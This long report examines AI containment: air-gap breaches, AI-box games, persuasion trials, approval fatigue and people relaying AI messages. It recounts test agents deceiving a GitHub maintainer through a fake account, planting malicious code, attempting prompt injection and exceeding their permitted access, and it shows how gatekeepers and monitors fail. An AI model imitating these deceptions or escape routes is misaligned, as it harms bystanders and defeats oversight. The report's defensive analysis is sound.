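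Stuxnet is probably the closest of these cases to an AI acting inside an isolated network. Its makers had built their instructions into it, so it could work without contacting them. It also defeated the monitoring that should have revealed it. Babcock and colleagues had this danger in mind when they asked for trustworthy logs. But Stuxnet could only carry out a plan that people had prepared in advance for equipment they had studied closely, whereas an AI agent could change its plan when something unexpected happened.

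In 2021, the security company ESET published the most systematic review of such attacks. It covered 17 families of malware, discovered over 15 years, that were built for air-gapped networks. According to *Jumping the air gap*, a talk on the review by Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2022), it included only malware that provided a hidden, offline way to communicate between an isolated system and the attacker.

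All 17 families used USB drives and attacked Windows computers, SecurityWeek reported. More than three-quarters relied on malicious files that exploited how Windows handles drives and shortcuts, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's research site. Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts in the previous decade, but those fixes help isolated machines only if somebody carries them across. An organisation that allows few transfers across the air gap therefore gives malware fewer chances to get in, but may leave its machines easier to infect.

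Four of the 17 families appeared in 2020. SecurityWeek took this as proof that attackers were becoming more interested in isolated systems. It could also mean that researchers were getting better at finding the malware.

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that isolated machines can leak data through electromagnetic, acoustic or optical signals, but ESET found no actual or suspected case of an attacker doing this. ESET's definition would have included such a case, so the lack of one suggests that drives were the easier route. This evidence isn't conclusive, because such a leak would leave fewer traces than a file on a drive.

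Attacks on air-gapped networks have continued since the review. *RAMBO* (2024) recounts that in August 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported malware that reached isolated networks on infected USB drives, and attributed it to the espionage group APT31. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes two separate toolsets from one espionage group. ESET had detected the first at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021. The group then repeatedly targeted a government organisation in Europe from May 2022 to March 2024. ESET found it quite unusual for one group to deploy two such toolsets within five years.

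### The person with the drive

People carried the drives in these cases, and most of them probably didn't know they were helping an attacker. An employee might copy a report from an office computer to an isolated one, then bring back a set of figures. If malware controls the office computer, the same trips can carry the attacker's instructions in and stolen files out. If the employee makes one trip a week, the attacker gets one exchange a week, a slow pace that espionage groups can tolerate.

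Limiting how much data can leave through a gateway also doesn't stop someone from using a drive. A person could copy a 1-terabyte model onto a pocket-sized drive and carry it out in an afternoon.

Disconnecting a network can lead people to carry more devices into the site. NCSC advises operators of industrial systems to have a tested plan for isolating a site in an emergency, and notes that suppliers may then have to visit instead of working remotely. A visiting engineer usually brings a laptop, and NCSC's example of contamination is an infected laptop that someone connects to a production network. Data diodes can help, since an operator may be able to keep one-way monitoring links running while cutting everything else.

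To test how readily people connect a drive of unknown origin, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) left 297 USB drives around a campus of the University of Illinois, as described in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. Liu (2016), in a presentation about the study with the same title, reports that they used five types of drive, 30 locations and two times of day. The drives carried no malware, but their files contacted the researchers when somebody opened them. The first contact came in less than six minutes.

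Tischer and colleagues estimated that a real attack would have succeeded with between 45% and 98% of the drives. The range is wide because they could detect only when someone opened a file. The lower figure counts the drives on which someone did, about 134. The higher figure assumes that people plugged in every drive they took, about 291.

A drive's appearance did not make an attack more successful. But with only about 60 drives of each type, a difference of less than roughly 18 percentage points between two types could easily be due to chance.

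People told the researchers that they had connected the drives to find the owner, but their behaviour only partly supports this. Improbable Research's *Overtaken by curiosity* (2016) quotes the paper's finding that nearly half first opened holiday photographs instead of a prominently placed résumé, which would have been a better place to look for contact details. Some may have wanted to recognise the owner's face, and some were probably just curious.

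The 45% figure comes from a university campus, so it is weak evidence of how staff at a secure site such as a military base would behave. Students have little reason to expect an attack, and plugging in a strange drive breaks no rule that could get them fired. Staff at a secure site usually have training, and their computers may block unknown drives.

But an attacker may need only one success. Suppose that training reduces the chance of somebody connecting any given drive to 2%, and that an attacker leaves 297 drives. On average, people will connect about six of them, and if the chances are independent, the chance that nobody connects any is about 0.25%. Blocking the USB ports would protect the site better than asking everyone to be careful.

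The experiment also covers only stray drives. When malware copies itself onto a drive that an employee already uses for work, the employee can spread it just by doing their job, without being curious or careless.

### Cases without a denominator

ESET's review shows that attackers can cross air gaps, but not how often they succeed, because nobody knows how many isolated networks exist or how many of them attackers have tried to enter. Suppose each of the 17 malware families got into ten networks, for a total of 170. That would be 17% of the world's air-gapped networks if there are 1,000 of them, but 0.17% if there are 100,000.

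Breach statistics are better for ordinary businesses than for air-gapped networks. In the UK government's 2025–26 survey, summarised by Osborne Clarke, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack. The survey can give a percentage because it includes businesses that had nothing to report, whereas ESET started from malware that had already been found and so can't give a comparable figure.

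Unreported cases could make air gaps look either more or less effective than the public record suggests. An isolated network that has kept attackers out for thirty years doesn't make the news. But a successful spy has reason to stay hidden, and a government that discovers a breach may keep it secret. Breaches are also harder to detect on isolated machines, which can't automatically send alerts to a security company. ESET learned of the later GoldenJackal attacks partly from data sent back by its own products, which wouldn't reveal an attack on a network that doesn't use them.

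Several of the 17 families came from groups that researchers link to governments. That is probably partly because air gaps keep out attackers with fewer resources, but ordinary criminals may also have little interest in an embassy's files when they can extort money from a connected business.

For AI, the biggest gap in the record is that these attackers started outside the isolated network. They had to get malware in, get it to run and then get something back. An AI on the isolated side is already running, with the computing power and data its developers gave it. Human insiders are a closer comparison. Adam lists malicious users and administrators among the threats to a gateway. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network and carried them out on removable media. ESET's list leaves out cases like this because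 they involve no malware.

An AI also lacks some advantages that leakers and spies have. Manning could walk out of the building with a disc, and an espionage group has its own computers outside to receive the stolen data. A model that copied its weights onto a drive would still need someone to carry the drive out and a computer powerful enough to run it.

An organisation can ban USB drives and still do most of its work, as the US military did after 2008. But if it uses an AI behind an air gap, somebody will regularly have to carry the AI's answers across, on a drive, on paper or by retyping them.

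## Experiments on whether people can be persuaded to open the boundary

An air gap that lets an AI's answers out depends on the person who reads them and decides what to do next. For a long time, people could only guess whether that person would resist an AI arguing for its own release, though some tried to find out by playing a game. More recently, researchers have run controlled trials of persuasion and measured how carefully people check agents' requests.

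### The AI-box game

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box game in 2002 to answer people who said they could never be talked into releasing a boxed AI. One person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out.

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean in July. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out.

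After these games he wrote down rules. The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking them into it doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can step out of character. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

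A gatekeeper can therefore win by typing "no" for two hours. But the rules take away some protections that a real gatekeeper would have. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think it over, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that it has provided one and decide the result of any test of the cure.

Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into a release. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. His account matches the often-repeated figure of three releases in five games.

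Five games are too few to estimate the release rate precisely, since three releases are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Higher financial stakes may make gatekeepers harder to persuade, as Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games but only one of three at high stakes. But if the stakes made no difference, three wins distributed at random among the five games would still include both low-stakes games 30% of the time. The gatekeeper who released him at high stakes later wrote that they had intended to be indifferent to the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

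Other players have had mixed results too. LessWrong's wiki entry on AI boxing reports that Justin Corwin played 26 games as the AI, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. It says that he and Yudkowsky both won many of their games but not all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), a player called Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage had lost a game before these and lost two more soon afterwards, and wrote that gatekeepers should win by default.

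In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer who writes as Datawitch describes releasing the AI, played by a housemate, after about four hours. No money was at stake, and Datawitch had felt certain of winning. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, a person who played the AI describes preparing a new strategy and losing with it.

### What the game can show

Critics often object to the secrecy. A reader of Datawitch's post pointed out that, without a transcript, the AI player in a reported release might have bribed the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper might also have agreed to pretend, to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because people who read one would say they would never have given in to those tactics, although the AI player might have tried different ones on them. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*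 (pinkgothic, 2015) described a game that the AI player had won, and one reader replied almost exactly as Yudkowsky predicted.

Datawitch adds that both players would have talked differently if they had expected an audience. As a compromise, a trusted outsider can read the log. Someone did this for the game that Tuxedage won as the AI, and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. This makes it less likely that the players cheated, but people who haven't read the log still can't judge whether the gatekeeper gave in too easily.

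The players also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who favoured boxing and couldn't imagine losing. One reader who had won as gatekeeper suggested to Datawitch that easy wins for the gatekeeper may go unreported. Two other readers offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make them open the box.

Yudkowsky's defenders can rightly reply that he was testing the claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in, which one honest release refutes, however unusual the gatekeeper. But a laboratory choosing its gatekeepers needs to know how often people like them would give in, and these games can't provide that rate.

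Another objection is that a person plays the AI. *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that Yudkowsky's opponents knew they were writing to him, not guarding a machine. It adds that real prisons generally hold people of ordinary intelligence, who can't talk their way out. Datawitch replies that a superintelligence would be much more persuasive than a housemate and would have far longer than a few hours. If a person can win, a superintelligence should find it easier.

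Differences between the game and a real gatekeeper's situation weaken that inference. A gatekeeper who gives in during the game may lose a small bet, while a real one might cause a disaster. But a real gatekeeper could also have better reasons to open the box. A real AI might offer a medicine that works, which the AI player can't do because the rules forbid offering anything of value outside the game.

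The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage later concluded that it had been the wrong choice, and described going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. A compulsory delay after the decision, with no further messages from the AI, might have prevented the release. Experiments under Yudkowsky's rules can't test such a delay, because the AI player can skip it.

### Trials with thousands of conversations

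Controlled trials assign people to persuaders at random and publish the measurements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by providing information.

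| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

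The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent eight more hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them, and no individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

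The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

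A gateway could impose the same limits on message length and speed. In this trial they reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points out of about 14, so they might do more against persuasion than the sizes of the messages suggest. But most of the effect remained, and the slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could each give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, with an AI about an unrelated subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to Claude and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

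This makes the AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers, though the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two is more certain, at 14.7 pence, give or take about 3.4.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, after a median of ten months. Among the 2,782 people who returned from the policy experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a measurable effect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

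### From a changed opinion to a release

The participants in these trials were online volunteers with no instructions to refuse, and people can usually change their opinion about a policy without losing anything or breaking a rule. A trained gatekeeper has instructions to refuse, knows that the other party is an AI and expects it to argue.

An average shift in opinion is also weak evidence of how many people would take a forbidden action. Someone whose support for a proposal rises from 5 to 18 out of 100 still firmly opposes it. But among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, which is only a slight reason to train gatekeepers.

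Donating is closer to a gatekeeper's decision because it is an action that costs something. But it cost at most £1, and few people object to a children's charity. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave about 13 pence more. Deciding whether to open a boundary is more like deciding whether to give at all, where the AI's lead was smaller, than deciding how much to give.

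In other respects a gatekeeper's task is harder. The conversations could continue every day for years, and the gatekeeper might come to rely on the AI or like it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Their follow-up suggests that a gatekeeper's judgement would recover after months away from the AI, but it doesn't show how much a one-day delay would help.

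Experiments can better approximate a gatekeeper's position by giving participants something to lose. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), people earned $1 each time they chose the best option for themselves. A persuader, either a person or OpenAI's model o3, tried to get them to choose the option the persuader preferred. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave decision-makers feedback during the task, so they could learn how far to trust a persuader.

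The analyses in these two papers cover 184 and 263 trials. That may be enough to detect a large difference between persuaders, but a laboratory would want gatekeepers who fail much less than once in a hundred conversations. An experimenter would need about 3,000 conversations without a release to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

### What people approve when agents ask

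An agent may not need to persuade anyone. Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, so their users act as gatekeepers many times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they review plans more critically than single commands.

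Anthropic also tested how well people notice a bad request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

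The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers who were. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Its data from real use are consistent with the study's result. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users could choose between the two modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different kinds of work.

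People did considerably better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

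The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. At four rules each, the group must have had 35 members, who faced 245 unrequested actions in total, so about 60% got through. People who decided on every action separately blocked about 20 percentage points more but still let through roughly 40%.

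That is much better than the result for Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands. But Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, and the requests they reviewed were about everyday matters rather than computer commands. More than a third of the agent's actions were unrequested, so anyone paying attention would soon have started looking for more. Bad requests would probably be much rarer at a real gateway, and a reviewer who hasn't seen one for a month may have stopped expecting them.

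Even careful reviewers sometimes have too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, so whoever approves it approves everything inside without seeing it.

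People who often approve an agent's actions don't necessarily trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Experienced users may also be watching the overall course of the work instead of checking each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often.

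### A small chance, many times

One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued with another approach. A gatekeeper may therefore have to withstand a series of attempts.

Suppose a gatekeeper has a 0.1% chance of giving in during any one conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance of holding firm through a thousand conversations is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. In general, the chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of failure in each.

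| Conversations | 0.1% chance of failure in each | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

The organisation with 1,000 agents and 200 people would have a thousand conversations a day if each person had five. Gatekeepers who fail once in a thousand conversations would probably let something through on the first day. If they failed once in 100,000, there would still be about a 10% chance of a failure within ten days.

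The 63% figure depends on the risk being the same in every conversation. If instead one person in a thousand is open to persuasion and everyone else would always refuse, a thousand conversations with a single gatekeeper carry a total risk of 0.1%. With 200 gatekeepers, the chance that at least one of them is open to persuasion is about 18%. Screening would help in that case, if anyone could identify these people in advance.

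The risk could also rise with each attempt. An AI that remembers earlier refusals can try something different, and the gatekeeper may become less attentive, as Anthropic's testers did. But the gatekeeper can report an attempt, and the report could act as one of Bostrom's tripwires and get the system shut down.

### Why two approvals are seldom independent

Requiring two people to approve each release seems to solve most of the problem. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a conversation and their failures are independent, both fail in one conversation in a million. Over 1,000 conversations, the chance of at least one joint failure is about 0.1%, compared with a 63% chance of at least one failure for a single gatekeeper.

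Now suppose that a tenth of the conversations that persuade one gatekeeper would also persuade the other. Both would then fail in one conversation out of 10,000, and the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 conversations would rise to 9.5%. That is still much lower than 63%, but almost a hundred times higher than if the gatekeepers failed independently.

Two gatekeepers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If both read the same message, an argument that convinces one may well convince a colleague with the same training. Choosing two people of different ages or politics might not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues found a statistically significant AI advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. If a request shows a command but not its effects, neither reviewer can see the danger. Both may also face the same deadline, and someone who sees a colleague's approval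 may check less carefully.

Anthropic's experiment shows that the failures of human and machine reviewers can overlap. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of these. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they should have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. They caught 137, or nearly 15%, of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. The commands that got past the classifier also seem to have been harder for people to notice. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the number missed from 116 to 110.

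Independent reviewers add little protection if each misses most bad requests. Two people as inattentive as the average tester would both miss a dangerous command about 75% of the time. It would take sixteen such people, all making independent mistakes, to bring that rate below 10%.

A laboratory can make approvals more independent by giving two reviewers different information and hiding each decision until both have made one. One reviewer could read the AI's message while the other, who never communicates with the AI, sees only a description of what the release would change. The second reviewer can't be persuaded by an argument they haven't read. But if the AI writes the description, both reviewers are again relying on its words.

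## People who carry messages across the boundary

The people in the approval experiments knew they had a decision to make. Outside experiments, much of what passes between AI systems and the rest of the world goes through people nobody appointed as gatekeepers. Some have been deceived, and some are careless. Others help because they believe it is right or feel attached to an AI, or they pass on a text without knowing that it matters.

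### The reviewer who did not exist

The best-documented deception began at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests what new models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran 122 trials in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the trials. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single trial.

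In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing software. The agent apparently mistook the project for part of its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. Such a project has a maintainer who acts as a gatekeeper by accepting or rejecting proposed changes.

Reuters reporters traced the public warning to Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas (Carrier Management, 2026). He had noticed the code while looking for projects that would improve his CV. The agent denied that anything was wrong. A second account, which the agent had created in the name of a German engineer, backed the denial and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" his accusation. He consulted Anthropic's Claude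 chatbot and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

According to AISI's summary, a maintainer caught the code. Reuters reports that the maintainer came round to the view of a stranger, a student, so the project's defence depended on that student happening to look. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Even careful testing carried risk, as Willison's diagram shows that when a suspicious outsider tested the code in a sandbox, the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox.

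This account is unusually reliable because AISI had records of the runs and Reuters checked archived messages and emails from the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people or organisations. But AISI and Anthropic were reporting on themselves. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, and Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests.

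Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often agents deceive people. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. The runs also influenced each other, since one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

In August AISI could not say whether the agent understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often decided on invalid grounds that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real person outside the test did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express (*UK’s AI safety institute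 finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). Anthropic ran its own replays from a chosen point in the transcript, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, and three other models did so in 0–13%. These figures describe one situation, but they suggest that people can't protect themselves from such an agent by convincing it that they are real.

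A gateway might have stopped the messages, because the posts, emails and files all left AISI's machines. AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised an alarm on 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The behaviour had begun three days earlier. A rule that let agents download from GitHub but not post there would have blocked the whole exchange. Checking the messages' content would have been less reliable, because the agent's false denial looks much like a programmer's honest one. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. Its October follow-up, AISI (2026), says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

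People who refuse an agent may also face consequences. *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, 2026) reports that an agent allegedly published a disparaging blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python tool Matplotlib, after he rejected its submission. The agent's owner could have asked for the post.

### Doors left open

Careless people can breach the boundary without any AI influencing them. AISI admits that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In separate tests, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The employees who carried infected USB drives into isolated networks were also careless.

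These accounts are confessions, so they are credible about what happened, but like the known air-gap breaches, they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. If someone carelessly connects a machine around a gateway, the gateway can't log that traffic, and if someone writes a rule that admits everything, the log may show nothing unusual.

### A network for agents, with people in it

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, was meant for AI agents. Its participants debated their own consciousness, founded a religion with crustacean symbols and published manifestos against humanity, and people shared screenshots. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the security company Wiz then discovered an unprotected database showing that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and the news site 404 Media found that people could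 post as any agent.

Li also tried to measure how much of the activity people had directed, as a share of accounts rather than posts. Most agents on the site ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at a steady rhythm, and that an owner who intervened would disrupt it. Li therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Perfectly regular posting scores 0.

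Li could classify 9,838 accounts, those with at least five posts over fourteen days:

| Score | Li's reading | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The method can misclassify a technical fault as human influence. Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours, because its owner's laptop was off for a day. The score is above 1, so the account counts as human-influenced although nobody told it what to write. An owner could also schedule advertisements every four hours, and the account would count as autonomous.

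Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that their owners were paying attention, but not that they wrote the posts. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owners' Twitter profiles, were not significantly associated with the timing.

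Other researchers are more cautious. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers most of the site's 2.4 million posts up to the study's cutoff, concludes that its analysis can't distinguish autonomous accounts from those that people direct or operate. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) likewise warns that some content may come from people imitating agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Human instructions therefore shaped even the accounts in Li's autonomous group.

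The evidence is firmer for the posts that alarmed people. Li traced six viral themes and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, found that several of the most popular screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. People who shared the screenshots thought they were carrying news out of an AI network, but some of it was writing that humans had put there.

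Moltbook also offers a small natural test of whether agents pass messages on. One post asked every agent that read it to describe daily life with its human and to copy the invitation into its future posts. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that seven automated accounts produced the great majority of the resulting posts. Activity soon died away when those accounts stopped, and the paper found no evidence that agents that picked up the message passed it on to others. The audience may already have been shrinking by then. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week and then fell to less than a tenth of that.

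In effect, Moltbook already had a gateway, since agents posted through one public interface. The interface received the text and the account name, which didn't show whether the owner had dictated the post, suggested it or had no part in it. Stronger identity checks would stop strangers from using someone else's agent, but owners could still post their own words through their agents.

### Copying for a companion

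During 2025, some ChatGPT users began filling their social media accounts with text written by the chatbot. In the essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez describes searching hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, for this pattern. Users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct persona. They posted its declarations and shared prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some also saved descriptions of their persona so it could continue in another company's model. Lopez tried a few of the shared prompts, and about half produced something similar.

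Some users posted their chatbots' replies to each other, so that two AI systems conversed through two people. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes one of these users: "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez mentions 115 recorded cases and guesses that the total is between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Both numbers rest on Lopez's reading alone of public posts, found by searching for such cases, and Lopez admits to being disorganised about collecting data. Observers also disagree about how often a persona starts a project such as a website or a manifesto. Lopez calls this "very consistent", while CivAI puts the figure at about 30%.

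Chat logs are better evidence because they include what the chatbot wrote before the user copied it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations, revising it as they went.

The reasons people do this are disputed. One commenter on Lopez's essay suggested that they see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings. Lopez thought many also enjoyed feeling important, as the chatbot had assured them they were. Another reader thought the users were leading the chatbot, and compared it to a mirror that enlarges their own ideas. The answer matters more for the users' welfare than for the boundary, since the text crosses it whatever their motive.

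Babcock and colleagues asked for a reset between tests. This kind of help weakens it, because a user who saves a persona's description and pastes it into a fresh conversation restores some of what the reset removed.

A chatbot company handles every message to and from its own model, so it could notice the same paragraph leaving one conversation and entering another, but it can't follow the text to a competitor's chatbot. The company also wouldn't always understand the messages it saw. Lopez found two personas conversing in an encoding that most people can't read but a gateway could easily decode. Other messages were strings of symbols. Lopez gave one to several chatbots, and their translations shared little beyond vague themes. A strict gateway could block such strings, but a user attached to a persona could describe them in words.

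### Relaying without knowing

Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker. When he asked Claude to check his suspicions, he presumably showed or described one Anthropic model's output to another. A gateway at AISI could not have seen his question, and it would have looked to Anthropic like an ordinary request from a student. In this instance, the relay helped stop the attack.

The agent had also tried to use such relays. AISI reports that the agent attempted prompt injection, planting instructions where it expected other automated systems to read them. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to summarise a bug report also passes on any instructions planted in it, with no reason to think of this as carrying a message. AISI found no harm from the agent's attempts.

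People can also carry messages more slowly, through training data. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had a persona called Sydney. People wrote about it widely that year, and their posts helped supply later models with a description of it. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) compares 4,536 fables from 12 language models. For a third of the fables, the models had to play Sydney as they knew it from their training data, without the original instructions. No gateway between two running systems would catch this kind of transfer, because the first system may be gone before anyone trains the second. Lopez reports that some of the 2025 manifestos were openly meant to reach future models in this way.

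### What a gateway cannot read

Suppose an agent in the organisation with 200 staff sends a purchasing manager a report on four suppliers, and the gateway checks it and lets it through. If the manager pastes a paragraph into a request to another agent, the gateway can match the two texts. If she retypes it from memory in her own words, the gateway won't find an exact match, and a looser comparison would also flag every colleague who wrote about the same suppliers. If she stops ordering from one of the suppliers because of the report, it has changed what the company does without leaving any text to compare.

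The gateway can log what an employee read and what she did later, but not why she did it. She might have dropped a supplier because of a report she read, or because the supplier's last delivery was late. Lampson's rule of confining every untrusted recipient would mean keeping her in the building. Organisations have to rely instead on rules about who does what, and there is little evidence for those rules.

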